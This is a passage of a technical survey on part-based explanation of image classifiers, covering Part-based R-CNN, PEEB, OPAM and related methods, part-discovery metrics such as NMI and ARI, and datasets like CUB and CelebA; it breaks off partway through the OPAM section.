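# Part-based explanation of image classifiers: from labelled part detection to unsupervised part discovery

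## Parts, image classifiers and kinds of explanation

Part-based explanation is a family of methods for showing how an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into classes, reached its answer. The classifier looks for parts of an object, such as the head, wing and tail of a bird, and scores the possible classes by what it finds at each part. Anyone who doubts the answer can then check it part by part. The first neural systems of this kind learned their parts from boxes that people had drawn by hand. Later systems found parts without them, usually while learning from class names alone. A region that a network picked out during training is much less obviously an explanation than one that a person drew and labelled "head".

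Most of the work concerns fine-grained classification, which means telling apart similar classes such as bird species or car models.

### A sparrow and a wrong answer

Savannah sparrows and song sparrows are both small, brown and streaked. To identify a Savannah sparrow in a photograph, a birder would look for a touch of yellow near the eye and a shorter tail, but might still get it wrong. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues include many sparrows among the species that even experts can barely tell apart by eye.

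Suppose a classifier wrongly labels a photograph of a bird "song sparrow". The common way to investigate is with a heatmap, which colours each region of the photograph by how much it contributed to the answer. If the colour is on a fence behind the bird, the classifier has been relying on the background. If the colour covers the bird, the classifier used the right object but still got the answer wrong, and the heatmap doesn't show whether the error came from the eye stripe or the tail. *PDiscoNet* (van der Klis, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) starts from this limitation.

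A part-based classifier splits the single heatmap into several part maps. Each part map is a grid showing how strongly every image location belongs to one part. That allows a check on position: if the map that normally falls on birds' heads falls on the feet in this photograph, there is reason to distrust the answer, even though a heatmap would have covered the bird either way. Many of these classifiers also report part evidence, the amount that one part adds to the score of a class. Say the head adds 3 points to Savannah sparrow and 1 to song sparrow, the wing adds 2 to each, and the tail adds 1 and 4. Song sparrow wins by 7 to 6, and the tail is the place to look. (The numbers are invented, and real systems differ in how they combine the parts.)

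### From pixels to a feature map

The sum is useful only if the 4 points credited to the tail came from the tail. That depends on how the network turns pixels into features.

The backbone is the network that turns an image into a feature map, a grid of vectors with one vector for each location in the image. Researchers usually use a backbone that has already been trained on a large image collection, and they call it frozen if they leave its weights unchanged. Averaging the feature map's vectors over the locations in a part map gives the part vector, which the classifier uses to compute that part's evidence.

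In a convolutional network, each layer slides small filters over the grid below it, so a vector in the new grid depends on a small neighbourhood in the old one. The filter's step size is called the stride, and some layers have a stride of two or more, which shrinks the grid. In ResNet-101, a widely used convolutional network, the strides multiply to 32, so a photograph of 448 by 448 pixels becomes a grid of 14 by 14 vectors.

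Small neighbourhoods add up over many layers. The region of the input that can affect one vector is its receptive field, and Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a plain stack of $L$ layers:

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the filter width of layer $l$ and $s_i$ the stride of layer $i$. With filters three wide and a stride of two throughout, the field is 3, 7, 15 and 31 pixels wide after one, two, three and four layers. It is much larger in real networks, at 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101, according to the same work. Most photographs in the bird dataset are about 500 pixels on a side, so with ResNet-101 every vector in the final grid can depend on every pixel of the bird and the fence.

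Pixels near the centre of a feature vector's receptive field influence the vector more than those near the edge, because they have more paths to it through the network. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that this influence falls off in a bell shape and that the region with real influence takes up only a fraction of the theoretical field.

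The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), draws on the whole image from the first layer instead of widening its receptive field gradually. It cuts the image into square patches, so a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The vectors then pass through a series of self-attention layers. In each layer, the network compares the vector of patch $i$ with those of all the patches, turns the comparisons into positive weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to one, and computes the weighted average $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ is a vector derived from patch $j$. The result feeds into the new vector for patch $i$. Since no weight is exactly zero, the new vector for the patch on the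 sparrow's head includes some information from the tail and the fence even in the first layer. *Vision Transformers for Dense Prediction* (2021) describes the receptive field as global at every stage.

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured how far the mixing goes in practice by computing the average distance over which each attention unit draws information, using 5,000 images. In the lowest layers, some units drew on nearby patches and others on distant ones, while in the highest layers all of them drew on the whole image. Even in the final layer, however, a patch's vector resembled its own patch of the input more than any other, and the match was sharper than in a ResNet. Raghu and colleagues attribute this to skip connections, which carry each vector past the attention step and add it back in.

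So a part map can fall exactly on the head even though the vectors under it also contain information from elsewhere. This problem is called leakage, and van der Klis and colleagues list it among the limits of their method.

### What people label, and what "unsupervised" means

A labelled part is one whose name and position people marked in the training images. A discovered part is one the system found without such marks, and it has no name until somebody looks at examples and names it. Labelling can also be partial.

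| Supervision | What people supply | What the system must find |
|---|---|---|
| Part labels | The name and position of each part, usually with the class | How each part looks |
| Object boxes | A rectangle around the whole object, often with the class | The parts inside the rectangle |
| Class labels | One class name per image | The object and its parts |
| None | Images only | The parts, with no hint of which differences matter |

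In this literature, "unsupervised" usually means only "without part labels". Choudhury, Laina and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction*, state that their main system uses no part or species labels, but that it trains with correct outlines of each bird and that its networks had already learned from the class labels of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. PDiscoNet needs the class label of every training image. Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, use no part labels, class labels or text, and their backbone learned from images alone.

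The kind of label shapes which parts a model learns. Training on species names favors regions that help tell species apart, whether or not those regions have names. Maji, in *A Taxonomy of Part and Attribute Discovery Techniques*, warns that parts learned from class or object labels tend to be visually salient patterns that are not guaranteed to have a meaning. He gives the example of a method that groups image patches by appearance and so represents two styles of car wheel as two parts. An older model represents every object with the same set of parts, so when something hides a piece of the object, the model uses one part for both that piece and whatever is in front of it.

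### Kinds of explanation

A post-hoc explanation is computed after the model has been trained. Most heatmaps are post-hoc. A built-in explanation is part of how the model decides, for example when the class score is the sum of the evidence shown for each part.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model used to make its prediction. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) reviews the evidence against post-hoc methods. Some heatmaps barely change when the model's weights change, and others can be altered without changing the prediction. Building the explanation into the model removes this gap between explanation and prediction, but it doesn't guarantee faithfulness. The parts' contributions can add up exactly to the model's output even if the evidence credited to the tail came partly from the head.

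A concept-based explanation accounts for a decision using properties that a person can recognise across many images, such as "yellow stripe above the eye". A 2023 survey argued that explanations by discovered parts belong in this class. An explanation that uses recognisable concepts can still be unfaithful. For example, "yellow stripe" would be a false account of the decision if the classifier had relied on a fence in the background.

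### The datasets

Three collections of images recur in tests of part discovery, because people have marked parts in all of them.

CUB, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, about 60 for most species. Wah and colleagues gathered the photographs from Flickr, had five online workers click on each of 15 body points, such as the beak, throat and tail, and used the median of the clicks as the official position. Each image also has a box around the bird and answers to 312 yes-or-no questions about its appearance. In their 2011 baselines, a species classifier reached 17.3% accuracy when given the true part positions and 10.3% when it had to find them. According to the dataset's page at Caltech, its images overlap with ImageNet's, so a backbone trained on ImageNet may have been trained on some of the test images.

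CelebA contains 202,599 face images of 10,177 celebrities, according to MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*. Liu, Luo and colleagues built it for *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) and had a professional labelling company mark five points on each face (the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth) and label forty attributes. Part-discovery papers use much less of the dataset. Van der Klis and colleagues trained on 45,609 images, with the person's identity as the class, and tested on 283 faces from MAFL, a subset introduced in *Learning Deep Representation for Face Alignment with Auxiliary Attributes* (2014). Because the five points cover only the eyes, nose and mouth, they can't be used to measure how well a system separates hair from neck.

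PartImageNet is the hardest of the three. For *PartImageNet*, He, Yang and colleagues (2021) had annotators outline parts pixel by pixel in about 24,000 images from 158 ImageNet classes, which fall into 11 broad groups. This produced about 112,000 part outlines. The list of parts depends on the group. A quadruped has a head, body, feet and tail, a snake has only a head and body, and a car has a body, tyres and side mirrors. Horns count as part of the head. He, Yang and colleagues admit that no rule could make all annotators agree on where a head ends and a body begins, so there is some limit to how well any system can match the outlines.

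In practice, these datasets differ in how widely their images share parts. Nearly every face shows all five labelled points and most birds show most of their labelled parts, but tyres appear in only a few of PartImageNet's groups.

### Scoring discovered parts

Discovered parts have no names, so a tester cannot directly check whether "part 3" is correct. The older workaround is keypoint error. The tester fits a linear regression that predicts the annotated points from the centres of the discovered parts, then measures the prediction error on new images as a percentage of a reference length.

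Choudhury and colleagues showed that a model can score well on keypoint regression while finding only one part. Their hypothetical model locates a bird's throat perfectly and finds nothing else. Its keypoint error on CUB was 12.1%, slightly lower than the 12.6% of SCOPS, a part-discovery system that predicted four parts. The positions of a bird's keypoints are correlated, so the regression can estimate the others from one accurate point.

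They proposed two scores from the study of clustering in its place. Both treat the annotated points of the whole dataset as one pile and compare two ways of sorting it, by annotated name and by discovered part. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much one sorting reveals about the other. In a common version it is

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(U;V)}{H(U)+H(V)}$$

where $I$ is the information that the two sortings $U$ and $V$ share and $H$ is the entropy of each, roughly how finely it divides the pile. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) works on pairs of points. It counts the pairs that both sortings put together, subtracts the number expected by chance, and rescales so that perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0.

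Six points are enough to see how these behave. Take three photographs, each with one point marked "head" and one marked "tail".

| How the system groups the six points | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| Part A covers all heads, part B all tails | 1 | 1 |
| The same, but A and B swap places in the third photograph | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Part A covers everything | 0 | 0 |
| Six parts, one for each point | 0.56 | 0 |

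In the swapped case, the system separates head from tail cleanly in each photograph, but the scores collapse because part A does not mark the same body part in all of them. The ARI is computed from the 15 pairs that six points make. The annotation and the system each group 6 pairs together, and 2 of these pairs are the same. The number expected by chance is 6 × 6 / 15 = 2.4, so the index is (2 − 2.4) / (6 − 2.4) = −0.11. The last row shows a weakness of NMI, which gives partial credit for splitting the object into fragments. It is safest to read the two scores together and to compare systems with the same number of parts. Papers generally multiply both scores by 100.

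A result close to the third row has been seen on real data. Van der Klis and colleagues compared PDiscoNet on CelebA with a method that clusters the features of DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, using four parts each. The keypoint errors were nearly equal, at 11.1% and 11.4%, but the NMI scores were 76.0 and 1.4. The clustering method's parts covered things like hair and clothing, with the whole face as a single part, so all five annotated points fell into one group.

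Scores from different papers are not always comparable, even on the same images. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) merges the annotated points of CUB and CelebA into larger groups before scoring, which favours systems whose parts match those groups. Choudhury and colleagues report NMI both for whole images and for the object alone. The object-only score is stricter because background is easy to get right.

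They also used the stricter score to measure how much their "unsupervised" method relied on hidden labels. With features from VGG-16, a convolutional network, NMI on CUB fell from 39.7 to 31.9 when they removed the correct outlines and all training on class labels. With features from DINO, the version without any labels scored 42.7.

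## Part-based R-CNN: parts learned from labelled boxes

People name labelled parts before training begins, so no score like NMI is needed to find out what each part is. *Part-based R-CNNs for Fine-grained Category Detection* (Zhang, Donahue and colleagues, 2014) used such labels to train a neural system to find the heads and bodies of birds. Work on part models goes back to the early 1970s and has not moved steadily away from labels, since the best-known part model before Part-based R-CNN learned where parts lie without anyone marking them.

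### Parts on springs

The oldest ancestor is the pictorial structure, which describes an object as a set of parts joined by springs. A face has eyes, a nose and a mouth, and the springs let the distances between them vary a little. To find a face in a new photograph, a program searches for the arrangement of parts with the lowest total cost:

$$\sum_i m_i(l_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} d_{ij}(l_i, l_j)$$

Here $m_i(l_i)$ measures how badly part $i$ matches the image at location $l_i$, and $d_{ij}$ measures how far the spring between parts $i$ and $j$ stretches. The program chooses the positions of all the parts together, which helps with parts such as a lower leg that are hard to recognise without the rest of the body. In *Pictorial Structures for Object Recognition*, Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher cut the search to a few seconds on a desktop computer by allowing only tree-shaped connections and a restricted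 kind of spring. They learned the appearance of the parts and the springs from example images with known part positions.

Poselets also start from human annotations, but the resulting parts don't have to be anatomical. As Maji describes the method, people mark landmarks such as joints, and the program picks out configurations of landmarks that recur across photographs and help to detect a person. A poselet can be half a face in profile together with the right shoulder, so the parts may have no ordinary name even when people have annotated every training image.

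The deformable part model learns parts without part labels, using only a box around each object. It has a coarse template for the whole object, called the root filter, and eight finer templates for parts, each tied to the root by a spring. The part positions are latent variables, which training infers. Training first spreads the part templates over the strongest regions of the root filter. It then alternates between finding the best position for every part in each training image, with the templates fixed, and retraining the templates to separate objects from background, with those positions fixed.

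Labelling parts takes time and money. In *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues also avoid it because labels can make training worse if people choose poor parts. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2013) later ask, in *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models*, what the right parts of a sofa would be.

Adding the learned parts raised the average precision for people from 0.31 to 0.42 on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, a standard test of object detection. But Divvala, Efros and Hebert (2012), in *How important are "Deformable Parts" in the Deformable Parts Model?*, found that the movement of the parts mattered less than most researchers believed. When they gave the model more alternative versions of each object, grouped by appearance, they could switch off the movement entirely and still get results almost as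 good as the original model's. A good detection score is therefore weak evidence that the parts of such a model follow the anatomy of the object.

### One detector each for bird, head and body

Closely related bird species often differ in one small region, and its position in the image changes with the bird's pose. Earlier classifiers used deformable part models or poselets to find this region, but they generally needed a person to supply a box around the bird, even at test time. Zhang and colleagues wanted to remove that requirement, so they built on R-CNN, an object detector that runs a convolutional network on many candidate rectangles in an image and scores each one.

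The candidates come from selective search, an algorithm that proposes regions likely to contain an object of any kind. The network turns each candidate $x$ into a feature vector $\phi(x)$. Three linear classifiers then score that vector, one for the whole bird, one for the head and one for the body. In training, the system treats these as three unrelated kinds of object. A candidate is a positive example of a head if its overlap with the marked head box is at least 0.7, and a negative example if its overlap with every marked box is 0.3 or less. Overlap is the area two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. The system uses candidates between these thresholds as neither, because they would blur the distinction.

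Detectors trained separately can contradict each other. The head detector might respond most strongly to something outside the bird, for instance. So the system chooses all three boxes together, by maximising a joint score:

$$X^* = \arg\max_X \; \Delta(X) \prod_{i=0}^{n} d_i(x_i)$$

The box $x_0$ is for the whole bird and the others are for its parts. Each $d_i(x_i)$ is a detector's score, squeezed to lie between 0 and 1, and $\Delta(X)$ is a geometric term. In its simplest form, $\Delta$ equals 1 if every part box lies inside the bird box, with up to 10 pixels of overhang, and 0 otherwise. The fuller form multiplies this by

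$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i(x_i)\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\delta_i(x_i)$ is high when part $i$ is in a usual position.

The usual positions of a bird's head and body depend on its pose, and the nearest-neighbour version of the term accounts for this. The system takes the highest-scoring bird box, finds the 20 training birds whose features are most similar, and fits one bell curve to the positions of their heads and another to those of their bodies. The neighbours of a perched bird seen from the left will mostly be other perched birds seen from the left. A simpler version fits one mixture of four bell curves to all the training birds. In both versions, Zhang and colleagues set the exponent $\alpha$ to 0.1, because the raw values of the bell curves are so large that they would otherwise outweigh the detectors' scores.

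### How geometry overrules the best head detection

In an example with invented numbers, a sparrow faces left, with its pale tail tip pointing to the lower right. The best boxes from the bird and body detectors score 0.9 and 0.8. The head detector scores the tail tip higher than the real head, 0.80 to 0.70. In the 20 most similar training birds, the head is at the upper left, so $\delta$ is 1 for the real head and 0.01 for the tail tip. Raised to the power 0.1, these become 1 and 0.63. The body's position is typical, so its $\delta$ is also 1.

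| Candidate for the head | Head detector alone | All three detectors multiplied | Geometric term | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real head | 0.70 | 0.504 | 1 | 0.504 |
| Tail tip | 0.80 | 0.576 | 0.63 | 0.363 |

The detectors alone would have placed the head box on the tail. Requiring parts to lie inside the bird's bounding box would not have prevented this, since the tail is inside it too. Adding the nearest-neighbour term makes the method choose the real head.

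However, geometry has only a mild influence because the exponent is small. A position a third as likely as another loses only about a tenth of its score. In the example, that reduction would have left the tail tip ahead, at 0.516 to 0.504.

### From three boxes to a species

The system crops each box, stretches it to 227 by 227 pixels with a 16-pixel margin of context, and passes it through a separate network. All three networks start from the same weights, pretrained on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues then trained one further on whole birds, one on heads and one on bodies, each to name the species. The system concatenates the three feature vectors, and linear classifiers, one per species, score the result. If no candidate passes the threshold for a part, the system sets that part's features to zero.

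Cropping also limits leakage. The head's features can depend only on what falls inside the head rectangle and its margin. Some fence may fall in there too, but a tail at the other end of the bird can't. (It can still affect which rectangle the system picks, through the joint score.)

The CUB results are now of historical interest, but the differences between them are still informative. All the systems in this table used networks fine-tuned on CUB.

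| What the system receives at test time | Features of the whole bird only | Features of bird, head and body |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph | 62.75% | 73.89% |
| The photograph and the true bird box | 68.29% | 76.34% |
| The photograph and the true boxes for bird, head and body | | 82.02% |

Adding the head and body raised accuracy by 11 points when the system had to find the bird by itself. Part of that gain may come from magnification, because a head enlarged to fill the network's input shows more detail than it does in a picture of the whole bird. The previous approach, which found parts with a deformable part model and described them with features from a convolutional network, reached 44.94% accuracy without a box.

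For the last two accuracies in the table, 76.34% and 82.02%, the system has the true bird box, but only for the second does it also have the true head and body boxes. Misplacing the parts therefore lowered its accuracy by nearly six points, more than twice the 2.5 points it lost by having to find the bird. Even with perfect boxes, it misclassified 18% of the birds, so better localisation could not have eliminated all the errors.

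Zhang and colleagues also measured localisation directly, counting a part as found if its box overlapped the true one by at least half. Without being given the bird's bounding box, the system found 61.42% of heads and 70.68% of bodies. Much of the difficulty came from the candidate boxes, because the detector could only choose among those that selective search proposed. For 93% of heads, at least one proposed box had an overlap of 0.5 or more, but only 38% had one with an overlap of at least 0.7.

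The system named the right species more often than it found the head. With the bird box given, the nearest-neighbour geometric term raised the share of bodies found from 65% to 80%, but species accuracy by only one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the features barely change when a box shifts a little. This helps the classifier, but it means that a correct species label doesn't show that the boxes beside it are accurate.

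### What a person can read from the boxes

Part-based R-CNN marks parts in each photograph with named boxes, so a birder can see at once whether the "head" box is on the bird's head. Because the parts are named, nobody has to look through examples to work out what they are.

The boxes don't show how much each part counted. That information does exist inside the model, because the final classifier is linear and its score for species $c$ splits into a sum:

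$$s_c = w_{c,0}\cdot\phi(x_0) + w_{c,1}\cdot\phi(x_1) + w_{c,2}\cdot\phi(x_2) + b_c$$

The second term is the head's part evidence and the third is the body's. Anyone with the trained weights could compute them, though Zhang and colleagues, whose aim was accuracy, reported only boxes and species. The terms wouldn't fully separate the parts' influence, because the first is computed from the whole bird, head and body included, and would contain some of the head's influence. A reader also couldn't tell from a large head term whether the eye stripe or the beak had mattered.

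### What part labels cost

CUB gives some idea of how much labelling such a system needs. Five workers looked for each point in each photograph, which makes up to 884,000 judgements for birds alone. A classifier for cars or aeroplanes can't reuse any of them.

Besides the cost, labelling parts requires an agreed list of them. Birds have one, but a list that covered every chair or every building would be enormous, and Maji points out that many entries would have to be phrases like "top-right corner of the left handle". Labelling can also require expertise. Ordinary online workers can mark a wing, but often only specialists know the finer anatomical terms, which may be the ones needed to tell two similar species apart.

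Maji describes ways to annotate parts without naming them. In one, people see two objects of the same kind and click on the points that correspond. Different annotators make fairly consistent choices, and they match even windows that look nothing alike, which a method based on appearance would miss. In another, a player sees a blurred picture and clicks to sharpen small areas while deciding which of two categories it belongs to. The clicks show which regions people need to tell the categories apart. These regions are closer to what a fine-grained classifier needs than a list of body parts is, but a person still has to annotate every image.

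Zhang and colleagues planned to drop part labels too, by discovering parts as latent variables from object boxes alone, as the deformable part model had done.

### Named parts return through language

Ten years later, *PEEB* (Pham, Chen and colleagues, 2024) described another way to build a classifier with named parts, using a language model. People supply the names of the parts, but nobody marks their positions. For birds there are 12 parts, which come from CUB's 15 points by treating the left and right eye, leg and wing as one part each. GPT-4 wrote a short phrase about each part of each species, such as "stout, conical, and orange" for a cardinal's beak.

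PEEB builds on OWL-ViT, a vision transformer that finds objects in an image from a text prompt. The image encoder produces one vector per patch, and the text encoder turns the 12 part names into vectors as well. For each name, the system picks the patch vector that matches it best. One small network draws a box from that vector. Another converts the same vector into $v_k$, which the system can compare with the encoded descriptions. The score of species $c$ is

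$$s_c = \sum_{k=1}^{12} v_k \cdot t_{c,k}$$

where $t_{c,k}$ encodes the phrase for part $k$ of that species. Each of the 12 terms is part evidence in the full sense, with a name, a box and a phrase attached, and the terms add up exactly to the score. Part-based R-CNN left that sum buried in its weights.

Pham and colleagues trained PEEB to reproduce the boxes chosen by a larger version of OWL-ViT on about 235,000 photographs of some 10,700 bird species. The photographs included CUB's species but none of its test images. Without further training on CUB, PEEB reached 64.33% accuracy there. CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, scored 52.02% when given the common names of the species, but only 5.95% when given their scientific names. PEEB doesn't use species names, so renaming the species can't affect it. It does benefit from having seen the species in training, since its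 accuracy fell to 17.9% when Pham and colleagues removed all CUB species from the training images.

With further training on CUB, PEEB reached 88.80% accuracy, compared with 90.10% for the best black-box model in the comparison. A six-part version for dogs reached 92.20% on 120 breeds. PEEB's gain over the 73.89% reached in 2014 is weak evidence about the two ways of defining parts, because PEEB also has a far stronger backbone and much more bird data. A lower-resolution version of PEEB reached 86.73% with the large collection of bird photographs and 77.80% without it.

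People can also edit the text to change the classifier without retraining it. In one example, PEEB misclassified an eastern bluebird, a species not in CUB, as an indigo bunting. Pham and colleagues copied the bunting's 12 phrases, rewrote those for the throat and wings using a bird guide, and added the result as a new class. PEEB then classified the bird correctly.

To check that PEEB's decisions depend on its text descriptions, Pham and colleagues randomly swapped the descriptions between species. Accuracy fell from 64.33% to 0.88%, close to the 0.5% expected from guessing, which shows that PEEB does use the descriptions. The same swap barely affected an earlier classifier that adds descriptions to CLIP's prompts, whose accuracy went from 53.78% to 52.88%. That classifier displays descriptions as the reasons for its decisions but relies almost entirely on the species name.

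The text may not have the same meaning in PEEB as it does for a reader. Pham and colleagues checked the phrases for 20 species by hand and found factual errors in 45% of them. GPT-4 had described the blue bunting's blue belly as "soft, creamy white", and had used the same phrase for species with bellies of other colours. A model trained on such pairs learns a meaning for "creamy white" that differs from the usual one. Correcting the phrases after training therefore didn't help in general, but it raised accuracy by about 11 points on average for 17 species whose corrected phrases the model could already respond to.

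As with Part-based R-CNN, PEEB's boxes can also be wrong when the classification is right. Pham and colleagues counted a box as correct if it contained the matching point in CUB. The error rate was about 3% for beaks and wings, about a quarter for throats, and 69% for napes in photographs that PEEB classified correctly. When an explanation mentions the nape, it is therefore usually pointing to another place. Averaged over all parts, about 16% of boxes were wrong whether or not the species was right, so Pham and colleagues conclude that most classification mistakes arise in matching parts to phrases. PEEB also picks a patch for all 12 parts even when some are hidden, such as legs behind a branch, and a hidden part can still add to the score.

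When Pham and colleagues kept only the most frequently visible of PEEB's 12 parts, the model still identified the correct species, out of 200, in 45.44% of photographs. That one part may be very informative. But unlike Part-based R-CNN, PEEB doesn't crop its parts, so the patch vector credited to that part may also contain information leaked from the rest of the bird. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

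PEEB doesn't need people to click on parts in photographs, but someone still has to make sure its descriptions of the parts are correct. Pham and colleagues judged that correcting the descriptions of all 11,000 species would take too much time and money, and left it for later work.

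## OPAM and PARTICUL: part detectors found without part labels

Part-based R-CNN could learn to find heads only after people had marked the head in every training photograph. But a network trained only to name whole objects may already contain a head detector. Each vector in a feature map is a list of numbers, and each position in the list has its own learned filter. The values that one filter produces across the whole grid make up a channel. *Neural Activation Constellations* (Simon and Rodner, 2015) shows a channel whose values are high on the heads of both birds and dogs, although nobody had trained the network to find heads.

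OPAM and PARTICUL turn such channels into part detectors. Both find parts in the features of a trained network, without part labels, and then train a classifier with class labels.

### Choosing channels by position

A year earlier, *Part Detector Discovery in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Simon, Rodner and Denzler, 2014) had still used labels to choose the channels. For each annotated bird part in CUB, it kept the channel whose response was closest to that part on average. Simon and Rodner replaced the annotations with the relative positions of the channels' responses. In photographs of birds in the same pose, the response of a channel that detects heads stays at roughly the same distance and direction from the response of one that detects tails, while the response of a channel that detects leaves appears in a different place each time.

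Their method reduces every channel to one point per photograph. It calculates how strongly each pixel affects the channel's total output and keeps the pixel with the largest effect. The layer they used in VGG-19, a convolutional network, has 512 channels, so a photograph yields up to 512 points. (A channel that doesn't respond at all counts as hidden.) The method then searches for channels whose points form a star, in which every part has a fixed offset from a common centre. It minimises

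$$\sum_{i}\sum_{v}\sum_{p} s_{i,v}\, b_{v,p}\, h_{i,p}\, \lVert \mu_{i,p} - a_i - d_{v,p} \rVert^2$$

Here $\mu_{i,p}$ is the point for channel $p$ in photograph $i$, $a_i$ is the centre of the star in that photograph, and $d_{v,p}$ is the channel's offset from the centre in view $v$, such as birds facing left. The other three symbols are each 0 or 1. $s_{i,v}$ is 1 if photograph $i$ shows view $v$, $b_{v,p}$ is 1 if the model keeps channel $p$ for that view, and $h_{i,p}$ is 1 if the channel responds in that photograph. Nobody has marked the centres, so the method starts from the middle of each photograph and a random choice of views and channels. It then improves the offsets, centres, views and channels in turn.

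Suppose a bird sits 0.3 of the image width further right in one photograph than in another. The head channel's point moves from (0.2, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.3), and the tail channel's from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.5). Moving the centre right by 0.3 accounts for both changes, so their error is zero. A leaf channel whose point moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.8) does not match this shift, so the method drops it.

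Simon and Rodner fitted a separate model for each class, so they used the species labels to sort the photographs, although they describe their approach as "completely unsupervised". For the final classifier, they took the ten channels the models had selected most often, cropped each photograph around each channel's point, and combined the features of the crops with those of the whole photograph.

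On CUB, VGG-19 reached 71.94% accuracy with the whole photograph alone, 79.44% with channels picked at random, and 81.01% with the selected channels. Most of the gain therefore came from adding close-ups of places where the network responds to something, whether or not those places form a consistent set of parts. Some of it may also come from an estimated box around the bird, which the part-based versions used as well. Selection mattered more with AlexNet, an older and weaker network, which reached 52.20% with the whole photograph alone, 60.30% with random channels, and 68.50% with the selected ones.

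### One filter or many

Simon and Rodner acknowledge that their assumption that a single channel corresponds to a part is a limitation. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) tested that assumption in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, using a version of AlexNet trained to detect objects and photographs in which people had annotated 105 kinds of part. To help the filters match the parts, they used regression to shift and resize each filter's response region, and they searched for the best combination of filters. Even so, only 34 of the 105 parts emerged, mostly large or distinctive ones such as torsos, heads and wheels.

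For each object class, they also showed people the ten images that activated each filter most strongly, and asked whether the highlighted regions had anything in common. On average, 7% of filters responded to a part. But recognising a class depended mostly on about nine filters, and 40% of those responded to a part. This helps to explain why class labels can lead to parts at all. It also explains why earlier researchers, who had looked at a few striking filters, expected more filters to respond to parts.

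A part may instead correspond to a pattern across many channels, an idea known as population encoding. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) tested this idea in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*. Working with one kind of vehicle at a time, they cropped photographs using object boxes and ran them through a network trained on ImageNet. They then clustered the vectors at individual locations, ignoring each vector's position in the image. To use a cluster as a detector, they measured how close a new vector was to the cluster's centre.

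Across 35 annotated car parts, the best cluster for each part reached a mean average precision of 0.53, against 0.36 for the best single filter. The researchers roughly estimated that 70% of the clusters gathered image patches that looked alike, compared with 30% of the filters. The clusters still didn't match parts one to one. Many responded to two or three similar-looking parts, such as a car's side and front windows, and some responded to background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes or the tracks under trains.

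OPAM and PARTICUL both combine channels, in different ways. OPAM sorts them into groups, and PARTICUL learns a weight for each one.

### How OPAM finds the object

OPAM's grouping of channels comes from *The Application of Two-level Attention Models in Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2014), which divided the filters in one layer of a bird classifier into three groups by the similarity of their weights. One group responded to heads and another to bodies. Filters that responded to background noise tended to end up in one group, which somebody had to identify and discard. The system reached 77.9% accuracy on CUB with VGG features, but many of the patches it chose as parts contained mostly background or overlapped heavily.

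Peng, He and Zhao (2017), in *Object-Part Attention Model for Fine-grained Image Classification*, set out to fix both problems. Their model, OPAM, is trained with only a class label for each image, without bounding boxes or part labels. It finds the object before looking for parts.

OPAM generates image patches with selective search, the algorithm that supplied Part-based R-CNN with candidate boxes. A network already trained on the bird species scores each patch by the probability it gives to the correct species, and OPAM discards patches that score below a threshold. The remaining patches show the bird at many sizes and positions, so OPAM uses them as extra training images for a classifier.

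To locate the bird, OPAM uses a class activation map. The network behind this map averages each channel over the whole image and computes the score of a class as a weighted sum of the averages. The same weights can therefore split the score by location:

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_u w_u^c\, f_u(x,y)$$

where $f_u(x,y)$ is the value of channel $u$ at a location and $w_u^c$ is that channel's weight for class $c$. OPAM computes the map for whichever class the network predicts, keeps the locations with high values, and draws a box around a connected region of them. This box marks where the network found its evidence, which usually means the bird. When the bird blends into the background or something covers much of it, the box can be wrong, and then the parts will be wrong too.

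### Two spatial constraints

OPAM chooses its parts from the selective-search patches as a set $P$, by maximising a score:

$$\Delta(P) = \Delta_{box}(P)\,\Delta_{part}(P)$$

The object constraint, $\Delta_{box}$, equals 1 if every patch overlaps the object box by more than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. As in Part-based R-CNN, the product means that one stray patch rules out the whole set. The part constraint is

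$$\Delta_{part}(P) = \log(A_U - A_I - A_O) + \log(\bar{M})$$

where $A_U$ is the area that the patches cover together, $A_I$ the area where they overlap, $A_O$ the area that lies outside the object box, and $\bar{M}$ the mean value of the activation map over the covered area. Adding two logarithms amounts to multiplying what is inside them, so sets of patches can be compared by a simple product. Take an object box of 100 by 100 pixels and pairs of patches of 40 by 40 pixels, with invented map values between 0 and 1.

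| Pair of patches | Covered area | Overlap | Outside the box | Mean map value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the head | 2,000 | 1,200 | 0 | 0.9 | 720 |
| Head and body | 3,200 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1,920 |
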